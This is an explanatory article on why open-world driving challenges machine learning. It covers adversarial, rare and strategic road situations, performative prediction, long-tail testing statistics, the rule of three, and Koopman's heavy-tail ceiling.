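# Public roads as an adversarial environment for machine learning: why open-world driving is harder than benchmarks suggest

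## What does it mean to call the road an adversarial environment?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human. Much of the software now consists of machine learning models, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule. Driverless taxis are the most familiar use. Waymo, the company with the longest record, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* in 2026. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, requiring them to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

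In machine learning, an environment is adversarial if somebody in it chooses the model's inputs to make the model fail. The standard example is an image that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too slight for a person to notice. Much of city driving involves dealing with other people, but very little of what happens on a public road is adversarial in this sense. Roads still regularly produce situations that driving models handle badly.

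Public roads can be adversarial for three different reasons. The first is rarity without intent, as when a mattress slides off a roof rack, which is a problem only because it hardly ever happens. The second is strategic behaviour, as when a driver squeezes in ahead of a driverless car because such cars reliably brake. The driver wants a personal advantage and has no wish to harm anyone. The third is malice, as when somebody tampers with a stop sign to cause a crash. A system can cope well with any one of these and badly with the other two.

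### One crossing, two designs

Suppose the ego vehicle, the engineers' term for the car whose driving system they are discussing, is travelling at 50 km/h and is 45 metres from a marked crossing. A woman stands at the kerb, looking at her phone. Braking comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 32 metres to stop, so the system has roughly one second to decide whether to start braking.

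In a modular system, separate programs handle the steps in turn. Cameras record colours and signs, lidar measures distances by bouncing laser light off nearby objects, and radar measures speeds. A perception module turns these signals into a list of objects, such as a pedestrian standing half a metre from the road. A prediction module estimates what she will do in the next few seconds, for example an 80 percent chance that she stays and a 20 percent chance that she steps out. A planning module compares possible paths for the car and picks one that slows to 30 km/h before the crossing, and a control module converts the path into brake pressure. Engineers can test each module separately and find the one at fault after a mistake.

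The weak points are where one module passes information to the next. In the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that a perception module may score well on detecting objects while discarding information the planner needed. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a programmer decided what early systems recorded about each object. For a vehicle, that might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. If the list has no entry for "looking at her phone", the prediction module never receives that fact.

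An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path or controls. Nobody specifies the list. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with what happened in a recording and passes the error backward through the whole network, adjusting every stage. The network represents the woman as a string of numbers whose meaning emerged from training. Understanding AI suggests that some of them might encode the position of her head, arms and legs. Such a network can also take the phone into account if it matters. But when the car fails to slow down, there may be no readable list to inspect.

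Commercial systems mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses sensor signals into objects, and a slower model that handles both images and language, for unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. A separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. The model is still end-to-end in the sense that error signals run through all of it during training. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting otherwise. Axios pointed out that Waymo has a head start to protect, and the argument is unsettled. The designs all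 learn from records of past driving, which matters more here than that argument.

### Learning from recordings, and testing against them

Training data for driving consist of sensor recordings together with what the driver and the surrounding traffic did. In imitation learning, engineers train a model to reproduce what the recorded drivers did. The network processes thousands of approaches to crossings, and training reduces the difference between its path and theirs. Waymo long relied on data from human drivers, though its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. Guan and colleagues stress that a recording holds only one driver's choice on one occasion. Another driver might have done something different and equally safe.

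The theory behind machine learning assumes that the situations in training and in use are independent draws from the same probability distribution. The mathematics depends on this assumption, which describes a benign world where nobody changes the distribution, deliberately or not. When the distribution in use differs from the one in training, engineers call the difference distribution shift.

Imitation learning can cause distribution shift even on an empty road. Suppose the network steers a few centimetres too far left. Human drivers rarely put the car there, so the recordings contain little about how to get back. The next error is larger, and the car may end up off its route or in a collision. Perturbing the training examples so that they include recoveries partly corrects this drift, but it doesn't address the shifts caused by other people's responses.

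Testing has a related split between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, engineers score the model's planned path against a recording, and the plan doesn't affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it meets. Some tests combine elements of both. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark paper, distinguishes who controls the other road users from where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In its own set-up, the simulator generates new observations as the car moves, while everyone else follows a recorded path. At the crossing, the car could brake late and the simulator would render the kerb from the new position, but the woman would still step out exactly when she did in the recording. Waymo compares driving among such replayed traffic to "stepping into a video replay". This kind of test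 can reveal the steering drift, but not whether pedestrians would treat the car differently once they knew its habits.

Manufacturers also limit each system to an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which they mean it to operate. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard reference for these terms, gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A draft of the UN rules asked manufacturers to describe other road users and traffic context as well, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. But road users are easier to describe than to exclude. A taxi company can suspend service when it snows, but it can't operate in a city centre without meeting people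 who try to take advantage of its cars.

Remote assistance covers some of the remaining situations. A person at a distance advises or directs a driverless car when it sends a request for help. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, identifies an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The standard classifies real-time steering or braking from a distance separately, as remote driving.

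### Three objectives

Each of the three sources of difficulty corresponds to a different mathematical target. Let $z$ stand for a driving situation, $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss, a number that is higher when the model handles the situation worse.

With rarity alone, situations come from a fixed distribution $P$, and the aim is the lowest average loss:

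$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

In words, the model should drive well on average over everything that happens, with each kind of situation weighted by how often it occurs. An event that happens once in a million approaches to a crossing, with a loss a million times that of an uncomfortable stop, adds as much to the average as an uncomfortable stop at every approach. But a training set of 100,000 recorded approaches has about a 90 percent chance of containing no instance of it. The average is therefore a sound target, but an estimate of it from recordings can be far off. More data will improve the estimate because $P$ does not change, but the amount needed may be very large, since driving has a long tail of very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to affect safety.

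Strategic behaviour removes the comfort of a fixed $P$. How the car drives affects what other people do around it, so the distribution depends on the policy, that is, on the car's way of driving:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

The parameters now appear in both the loss and the distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops the general theory of models that alter what they predict. Its framework covers people who adapt to a decision rule to gain an advantage. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the theory, gives the example of loan applicants who rearrange their finances to suit a bank's credit model.

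In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster announces the chance that a biased coin lands heads, and the announcement itself changes that chance. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when left alone, and a fifth of any amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent is added to the real chance. A forecaster who learned from the undisturbed coin announces 70 percent, and the coin then lands heads 74 percent of the time. After retraining on the new tosses, the forecaster announces 74 percent, and the real chance rises to 74.8 percent. With further retraining, the forecast and the real chance both settle at 75 percent. Yet the forecast with the lowest squared error is 83.3 percent. The real chance is then only 76.7 percent, but the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

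Both points apply to driving. Retraining on fresh data as people react to the car can settle on a stable policy that isn't the best one. A car can also lower its average loss by changing what other people do, which is not always desirable. For example, a car that frightened pedestrians away from crossings would meet fewer of them, and would score better unless the loss counted the people still waiting at the kerb.

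The theorems transfer less well to driving. The guarantee that retraining converges holds only if the loss function has a single well-shaped minimum and people's reactions change only modestly when the model changes. Deep networks do not meet the first condition. The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data distribution, but people who share streets with a car for a year keep learning about it.

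Malice calls for a worst case in place of an average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave image classification the form that is now standard:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\, \ell(\theta; z + \delta)\Big]$$

Here an opponent takes an ordinary situation $z$ and applies the most damaging change $\delta$ from a set $S$ of permitted changes. A good model still performs acceptably after that change. How often the change would occur by itself no longer matters. A weakness that ordinary traffic would expose once in a century counts as much as a common one, because the opponent searches for weaknesses.

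Whether a model can be robust depends on $S$, the set of changes an attacker is allowed to make. No choice of model parameters can protect a car from an attacker who is free to ram it with a lorry. Mądry and colleagues insisted on stating the limits first, and for images a natural limit was a small maximum change to each pixel. Even with that limit, their best network for small colour photographs classified only 46 percent correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Nobody has an equally clear list of what a hostile person can do at a pedestrian crossing, so a claim that a driving system is "robust to attack" means little until its makers say which attacks they allowed for.

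### Most people want to avoid the crash

An obvious objection to calling the road adversarial is that traffic is largely cooperative. The woman at the kerb does not want to be hit, and neither do other drivers, who will brake or swerve to compensate for the ego vehicle's mistakes. An opponent in the worst-case formula does the opposite. Much engineering starts from the assumption of cooperation. *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2017) assumes that all road users react to one another and obey the traffic rules wherever physically possible. Under that assumption, and with perfect perception, a collision happens only if someone breaks a rule for no foreseeable reason and the car reacts too late.

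The objection is right about motives, and ignoring it makes a car drive worse. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) points out that other drivers are trying to reach their own destinations, which only sometimes conflicts with the car's goal. The paper describes cars that treat people purely as obstacles to avoid. They never manage to merge onto a highway, or they get stuck at four-way stops. Its alternative was a car whose planning accounts for drivers' ability to slow down, so it sometimes merges in front of them. In a driving simulator study with real people, that car did significantly better by its own objective than one that treated the person as an obstacle. A car that planned for the worst every nearby driver could do would often not move at all.

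The objection doesn't apply to obstacles such as a mattress on the road, though, because they have no motives. And the way human drivers cooperate with each other may not show how they will treat autonomous cars. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) points out that models of human driving learned without autonomous cars present may not hold once people encounter one. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023) speculates that some drivers might even become "combative" towards cars known for putting safety first.

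*Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes a middle position between trusting every road user and trusting none. It assumes that at most one nearby road user is uncooperative and that the rest will help to avoid a collision. Any of them could be the uncooperative one, so the method checks each in turn, works out the car's best response to the worst that road user could do, and counts the car as safe only if none of these cases ends in a crash. This assumption seems reasonable for an ordinary street, where one driver may brake hard for no reason but several almost never conspire. It would fail against a coordinated group, and it could fail in a pile-up, where several drivers lose control at once.

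Human drivers don't have to settle on one such assumption, because they revise their view of the people around them as they go. Anderson and Shumailov's *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* starts from the observation that a dog can tell whether it was kicked or stumbled over. People and animals have a keen sense of whether their surroundings are friendly or hostile, and drivers show their intentions through small changes of speed and eye contact as well as indicators. Machine learning systems mostly lack that sense. The woman at the crossing might step out because she tripped, because she expects the car to stop, or because she wants to trap it there, and for the first half second the sensor data could be identical. The car should make the same emergency stop in each case, but what it does next should depend on her reason. If she tripped, it should drive on once she is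 clear. If she expected it to stop, it should signal its intentions earlier at the next crossing, and if she wants to trap it, it should call for help.

Anderson and Shumailov propose that systems should focus on detecting hostile inputs, which they consider easier than withstanding them, and drive more cautiously when an alarm goes off. They also recognise that an attacker who knows about the alarm can trigger it deliberately by flooding an area with suspicious inputs, and so slow or stop a whole fleet without tricking any car into crashing.

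## What is the long tail of driving, and how much of it can testing find?

Most driving is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) describes an automatic search of 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for hard situations, such as animals on the road, sudden cut-ins and construction zones. The search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 percent of those as ordinary, leaving 0.03 percent of the original miles, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

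That figure shows how rare hard situations are, but not how many kinds there are. How much testing can achieve depends on how often the same problems recur. If the same hundred keep coming back, engineers can find and fix them one by one, but if nearly every problem is new, a test drive of any affordable length will miss most of them.

### What the tail is made of

The simplest way to describe the long tail of driving is as a list of rare objects. Perception models learn from labelled images, which show many cars and pedestrians but few horses, wheelchairs or fallen sofas. Developers can compensate by collecting more examples of the rare classes or giving them more weight in training. This helps only with objects that somebody thought to list, and even then models learn rare classes slowly.

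Objects are only part of the trouble, though. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort unexpected situations, which they call corner cases, into five levels:

- Pixel level: a leaf lands on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera.
- Domain level: the whole setting changes, as when a car from continental Europe leaves the Channel Tunnel and everyone is driving on the left.
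- Object level: a bear stands in a residential street.
- Scene level: familiar things appear in an odd place or number, such as a fallen tree on the road or a crowd of demonstrators.
- Scenario level: the problem emerges only over a sequence of images, as when somebody steps out from behind a parked construction trailer.

The levels run roughly from the easiest to detect to the hardest. The remedy is a set of detectors that can raise an alarm in the car or search stored recordings for useful training material. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), by Bogdoll and colleagues, reviewed the languages engineers use to describe scenarios. Their *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) built a machine-readable vocabulary for such cases, which also covers faults in lidar and radar. With a precise description, a simulator can produce many variations of a case that somebody has already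 imagined.

These taxonomies start from what people find unusual, which may have little to do with what a model has learned. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that an earlier taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet the automated systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They define a corner case by the training data instead. If $P_D(x, y)$ is the density of the training data at an observation $x$ with the correct label $y$, a corner case is a new observation for which

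$$P_D(x, y) \approx 0$$

Under this definition, a corner case stops being one once engineers add enough similar data, whether collected on the road or made by adding artificial fog to existing images. The definition applies to single images, so it doesn't cover cases that depend on knowledge such as "drive slowly near parked cars, because a child may run out". Schmidt and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

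ISO 21448, the international standard for harm that a driving system causes while working as designed, treats the long tail in terms of risk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts scenarios into four groups, by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Manufacturers must make the known hazardous scenarios safer and show that the car is unlikely enough to meet an unknown hazardous one. The standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. Diagrams of the four groups can mislead because the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the danger they pose. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard on this point and adds that manufacturers have to demonstrate a low risk from unknown scenarios by statistical testing.

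Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can always find enough of the long tail by testing. The usual workflow under ISO 21448 is to find situations that trigger bad behaviour, fix the behaviour and add the situations to a catalogue. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and a co-author warn that finding enough of these triggers may cost more than any company can pay if they have a heavy-tailed distribution. In such a distribution, rare kinds keep a large share of the total probability however many kinds engineers have seen.

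In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman also proposed a definition close to that of Schmidt and colleagues, in which an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data or missing from it, even if people see it every day. High-visibility vests, for example, are an edge case for a car whose training routes avoided construction sites. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor roadworks.

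An edge case may be an unusual combination of familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A decent training set contains plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps very few of these combinations. The number of combinations is practically endless, so Koopman does not expect more data to be enough. He proposes a car that recognises when it cannot handle a situation and asks a remote assistant for help.

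Koopman adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated car means "by definition" that it met something it was under-trained on. That makes the definition useless for predicting mistakes, because nobody can tell in advance how much training is enough. His older notion of a surprise is more helpful for counting and forecasting. A surprise is an encounter that the car handles unsafely because nobody prepared it for that kind of situation. Engineers can log surprises and measure how often they occur.

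### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Suppose a car has a constant chance $F$ of causing a death in any given mile, and each mile is independent of the rest. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is

$$(1-F)^n \approx e^{-Fn}$$

Now suppose the car is exactly as dangerous as an average human driver. How far must it drive before a clean record can no longer be put down to luck? If luck may account for at most a 5 percent chance, then $e^{-Fn} = 0.05$, so $Fn = \ln 20 \approx 3$ and

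$$n \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that after $n$ trials without an event, one can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below $3/n$.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing $\ln 20$, more exactly 2.996, by this rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If they did so without a death, their makers could be 95 percent confident that the cars' death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

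Each death during testing raises the number of miles required. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, used a slightly higher human rate of one death per 85 million miles. They calculated that showing a fleet's death rate is no higher than this would take 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. Measuring the rate takes far more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20 percent.

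Testing for less serious events takes far less driving because they are more common. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, an automated car would need only about 1.6 million crash-free miles to show that it crashes less often. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German reliability consultancy's final report on a joint research project, compares Waymo's crashes in San Francisco with those of human ride-hail drivers there. It concludes that road driving can provide proof of safety, at least in cities. Kalra and Paddock had thought this impossible for deaths, but they were writing when Google's 55 test cars had covered 1.3 million miles, and Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles. Still, minor crash rates can't simply be extrapolated to deaths, because automated cars may have a different mix of minor and fatal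 crashes from human drivers.

The calculation rests on three doubtful assumptions. One is that failures are independent, but every car in a fleet runs the same software and has the same faults. Koopman, Kane and Black list events that affect many cars at once, including blizzards, the change to daylight saving time and Halloween costumes. A thousand cars driven through one mild October therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent miles would.

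The other two assumptions are that neither the software nor the roads change. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) noted that every software update, perhaps one a week, and every change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. On a strict reading, each update sets the mileage back to zero. Another engineer replied in the same thread that the assumptions are normally wrong but the calculation is still worth doing, because a safety claim that fails even when everything stays constant was far too optimistic.

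### Two worlds with the same failure rate

The rule of three counts deaths regardless of cause, but the causes matter a great deal to engineers who want to use test results to improve a car. Koopman (2018) showed this with a simple example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop.

Imagine two worlds in which a car meets one surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once per 100 million miles. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once per 100 billion miles. In both worlds, engineers drive a billion test miles, log every surprise, and fix each kind they saw. Assume that every fix works, but only on the kind of surprise it was designed for.

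If a kind turns up $x$ times on average during the test, the chance of seeing it at least once is $1 - e^{-x}$. In the 100-kind world, $x$ is 10, and the chance that the test misses any of the kinds is about 1 in 220. In the 100,000-kind world, $x$ is 0.01, so the test finds about 1 percent of them.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
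| Average encounters with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | nearly all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Rate after fixing every kind seen | close to zero | one per 1.01 million miles |

The engineers in the world with 100,000 kinds have made ten times as many repairs, but their car is only 1 percent better. The other 99,005 kinds remain, each as rare as before. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion test miles, or more than 3,000 years with the hundred cars in the RAND calculation. Koopman calls this limit the heavy-tail ceiling.

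A simulator can run a known rare event a million times overnight, but as Koopman, Kane and Black point out, somebody still has to learn which rare events to include. Crash records help only partly, because they under-represent situations that human drivers handle well or avoid. For example, if people slow down on tight bends without thinking, the records contain no sign that an automatic braking system fails there.

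### Repeats tell the worlds apart

Engineers don't know how many kinds of unexpected problems there are. After a billion miles, their log would hold about 1,000 problems whether there were 100 kinds or 100,000, so the failure rate would be the same. But with 100 kinds, each would appear about ten times, while with 100,000, almost every entry would be unique.

A standard statistical method, Good–Turing estimation, turns this difference into a number. Statisticians have used it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to machine learning systems. If a log contains $n$ surprises and $f_1$ kinds appear in it exactly once, then

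$$\text{chance that the next surprise is of a new kind} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This works because if we remove one entry from the log, the rest will include another of its kind unless that kind appeared only once. The share of entries whose kind appeared only once therefore estimates how often a surprise is new to a log of about this length. That share is close to zero in the 100-kind world and 990 out of 1,000, or 99 percent, in the 100,000-kind world.

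Dividing $f_1$ by the test mileage instead gives the rate of surprises that would remain after engineers had fixed everything they found. In the world with 100,000 kinds, that rate is 990 per billion miles, or one surprise every 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's answer. Engineers can calculate it without knowing how many kinds exist.

They don't have to wait for a billion miles either. After 100 million miles, both logs contain about 100 surprises. In the 100-kind world, these cover about 63 kinds, 37 of which have appeared only once. In the 100,000-kind world, all 100 are probably different. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, a first repeat becomes more likely than not after 13 surprises in the 100-kind world and after about 370 in the 100,000-kind world.

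In the 2020 blog post *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)*, Koopman himself recommends tracking the rate of surprises. The idea comes from software engineering, where developers have long plotted the number of bugs they find each week to decide when a program is ready to ship. Koopman argues that a company should release a car only when surprises are rare enough, because they will probably keep arriving about as often. A company can track this rate and also count repeats. A low enough rate is acceptable whether or not surprises repeat, because it shows how dangerous the car is now, while repeats show whether more testing and fixing will make it safer.

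Engineers who fix problems as they go can also track how often surprises occur. Surprises soon become rarer in the 100-kind world, but their rate hardly changes in the 100,000-kind world. JHP fits a standard reliability model to the times at which new scenarios appeared during test drives and uses it to estimate how often unknown ones will still appear. Once a fix lets the car handle a situation well, that situation no longer shows up as a surprise, so engineers must keep logging it to count repeats.

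It is harder to decide when two surprises are of the same kind. A surprise logged as "pedestrian in the road" will recur often, but one logged as "child in a yellow raincoat among reflected red lights" may never recur. Pal and colleagues show this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. When they used 14 everyday activities as the categories, most had a reasonable number of examples. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of categories to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, with the same recordings covering them less and less well. When they divided the data more finely still, situations with fewer than five examples made up about 95 percent of the total. They found a similar figure in hospital records but did not test the method on driving. For a car, it is sensible to count two surprises as the same kind if one fix would resolve both.

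Repeated surprises can also be misleading when they come in clusters. If a snowstorm strands forty cars in one night, the log gains forty similar entries, and the tail looks lighter than it is. Counting the storm as one surprise avoids most of the error.

A related method estimates when to stop looking for new types of traffic scenario. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as the problem of a child who wants to know how many football stickers to buy to fill an album. They add an imaginary undiscovered type to the known types and calculate how many recorded scenarios it would take to find every type at least once. If the imaginary type makes up one scenario in 1,000, about 3,000 recordings usually give 95 percent confidence, as the rule of three would suggest. If the known types include some as rare as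 one in 10,000, the figure rises to about 46,000. Three of the four distributions they tried were invented, and the fourth came from real driving data.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to German motorway recordings, using a neural network to define the categories. It also examines how the choice of categories affects the data needed. Choosing categories presents the same difficulty as deciding what counts as a kind of surprise.

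The sticker method suits common traffic patterns better than the long tail. If a car meets one scenario per mile, a type that makes up one scenario in 1,000 turns up about every thousand miles, far too often to be the kind of event that determines a death rate. In the RAND study, the average distance between deaths is 92 million miles. To rule out an unseen type that rare, engineers would need 275 million recorded scenarios, which at one per mile matches RAND's figure of 275 million miles.

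### Is the real tail heavy?

Koopman hedges his claims about the heavy tail. The slide after the two-worlds example is titled "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote that a heavy tail "could" defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. In 2026 he still wrote that the distribution "might" be too heavy-tailed for engineers to catch enough rare events.

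The obvious evidence would be a fleet's log of surprises with the repeats marked, but the available measurements of driving cover other things. Xu and colleagues sorted difficult situations into 11 clusters, with intersections, debris and pedestrians among the largest, but a cluster as broad as "pedestrians" could contain ten kinds of surprise or ten thousand. They also selected situations for being difficult, whether or not the car had handled them badly. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports heavy-tailed variation in data from the United States, Europe and China, for both human-driven and automated vehicles, so extreme behaviour is more common than a bell curve would predict. But this doesn't show that there are many kinds of surprise, because the intensity of a single behaviour, such as braking, can have a heavy tail.

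Conventional software provides better evidence, though only by analogy. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball studied how large programs become more reliable as testers find and remove bugs. Any single bug's chance of surviving falls exponentially with the number of tests, but measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems showed that the failure rate of the whole program falls much more slowly. After $t$ tests, the chance that the next one fails is about $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant, so doubling the testing only halves the failure rate.

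Their explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how often they cause a failure. Let $\varepsilon$ be the failure rate of one bug, and suppose that the number of bugs with rates near $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. This means equal numbers of bugs in every tenfold band of rarity: as many that strike once in 1,000 to 10,000 tests as once in 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up the bugs that have survived $t$ tests, weighted by how often they cause failures, gives

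$$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{k}{t}$$

Testing removes the common bugs first, and each further gain takes longer than the last.

If surprises on the road followed this pattern, the result would fall between Koopman's two worlds. With 100 kinds of surprise in every tenfold band of rarity, $k$ would be about 43, and after a billion miles of driving and fixing, the car would have one surprise per 23 million miles. That is far better than one per 1.01 million, but making surprises ten times rarer would require ten times the driving. No one has shown that surprises on the road follow the same pattern as mainframe failures. Still, the pattern appears in real systems that engineers repaired for years, which suggests that both of Koopman's worlds are extremes. His example shows only that a billion test miles could be nearly worthless.

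### Does one fix cure many kinds?

The two-worlds example also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into families of 100, and that fixing any member fixes the whole family. Each of the 1,000 families would then turn up once per billion miles on average. A billion test miles would reveal about 63 percent of them, and fixing those would lower the rate to one surprise per 2.7 million miles. With families of 1,000, there would be only 100 families, each turning up once per 100 million miles, the same as in the 100-kind world.

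Whether such families exist is the main point of disagreement in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay with a long exchange of comments. The essay's author imagines a car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to produce a new failure. That gives $100^6$, or a trillion, places for something to go wrong, and patching one leaves the others as they were. (The calculation counts the same six subsystems many times over in different orders. Counting each group once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to patch.)

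One commenter answered that a typical failure in a mediocre self-driving car is software mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for one riding it, not six subsystems interacting. A trillion failures may be possible without being likely, and better recognition of people with bicycles would prevent many failures at once. This reply is stronger for machine learning, because engineers train models to handle cases they have not seen. Adding artificial fog to training images, for example, should also help a model handle fog that differs from the fog in those images.

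The evidence from fleets is less encouraging. Koopman cites a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end models are part of the reason, because it can be laborious to work out which new data would correct an unwanted behavior, but he calls this speculation. A fix can also break something that used to work. Repeating the same tests until the car passes shows only that it is free of the faults those tests can reveal. Koopman, Kane and Black call this the pesticide paradox, after the pests that survive repeated spraying.

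Engineers can check how widely a fix applies by holding back some related situations when they retrain the model, then testing whether the car handles those too. If it does, they have fixed a family of related situations. Without such a check, a company that announces it has fixed a thousand edge cases has not shown whether it will run into fewer new ones.

### A bounded tail and a growing fleet

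*What's Hard About Long Tails?* opens with a more alarming argument, about a fire insurer. Claims of $5 million come about once a year, claims of $25 million once a decade, and larger ones less often still, with a tail so heavy that the expected loss is infinite. Preventing the yearly fires hardly matters, because the largest ones dominate the average. Commenters objected that an insurer can't pay out more than the total value of its policies, and that this cap makes the expected loss finite. The author agreed that practical long-tail problems mostly come from large numbers of unrelated events, each with limited consequences.

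Because a single crash can kill only so many people, the total risk from surprises matters more than the number of kinds. If 100,000 kinds of surprise together produced one surprise per billion miles instead of one per million, nobody would need to hunt down the kinds, because the car would already be very safe. A heavy tail limits how much a company can gain by patching individual cases, but a car can still be very safe if its general skills are good and it slows down or asks for help when something looks wrong. Waymo's cars already have fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, even if the supply of edge cases is endless. Koopman accepts that the aim has always been to catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, rather than to catch them all. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

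A growing fleet has more incidents even if its risk per mile is bounded. In the 100,000-kind world, a company whose cars drive 10 million miles a year has about ten surprises a year. At a billion miles a year it has about 1,000, or nearly three a day, and almost all are of kinds it hasn't seen before. The risk per mile is the same, but there are a hundred times as many unfamiliar problems for engineers to investigate and for newspapers to report. In the 100-kind world, a company driving a billion miles a year would see every kind within the first year.

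Growth also changes where the cars drive. The local customs Koopman knows include people reserving parking spaces with chairs, and students running from the bus across a busy road a few minutes before lectures start. A new city has its own customs, weather and road layout, so a company that relies on its log from the old city will underestimate how many new kinds of situations to expect.

A large fleet in one city is also more exposed to events that affect all its cars at once. A power cut can turn off hundreds of traffic lights. A company with only enough remote assistants for an average day would then have many stopped cars waiting for help.

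## Why do models learn rare situations so slowly?

In Koopman's example of the two worlds, engineers can fix any surprise they have logged. To fix a machine learning model, they usually add recordings of the situation to the training data and retrain the model. But a handful of new examples among many millions may hardly change how the car drives.

### The curse of rarity

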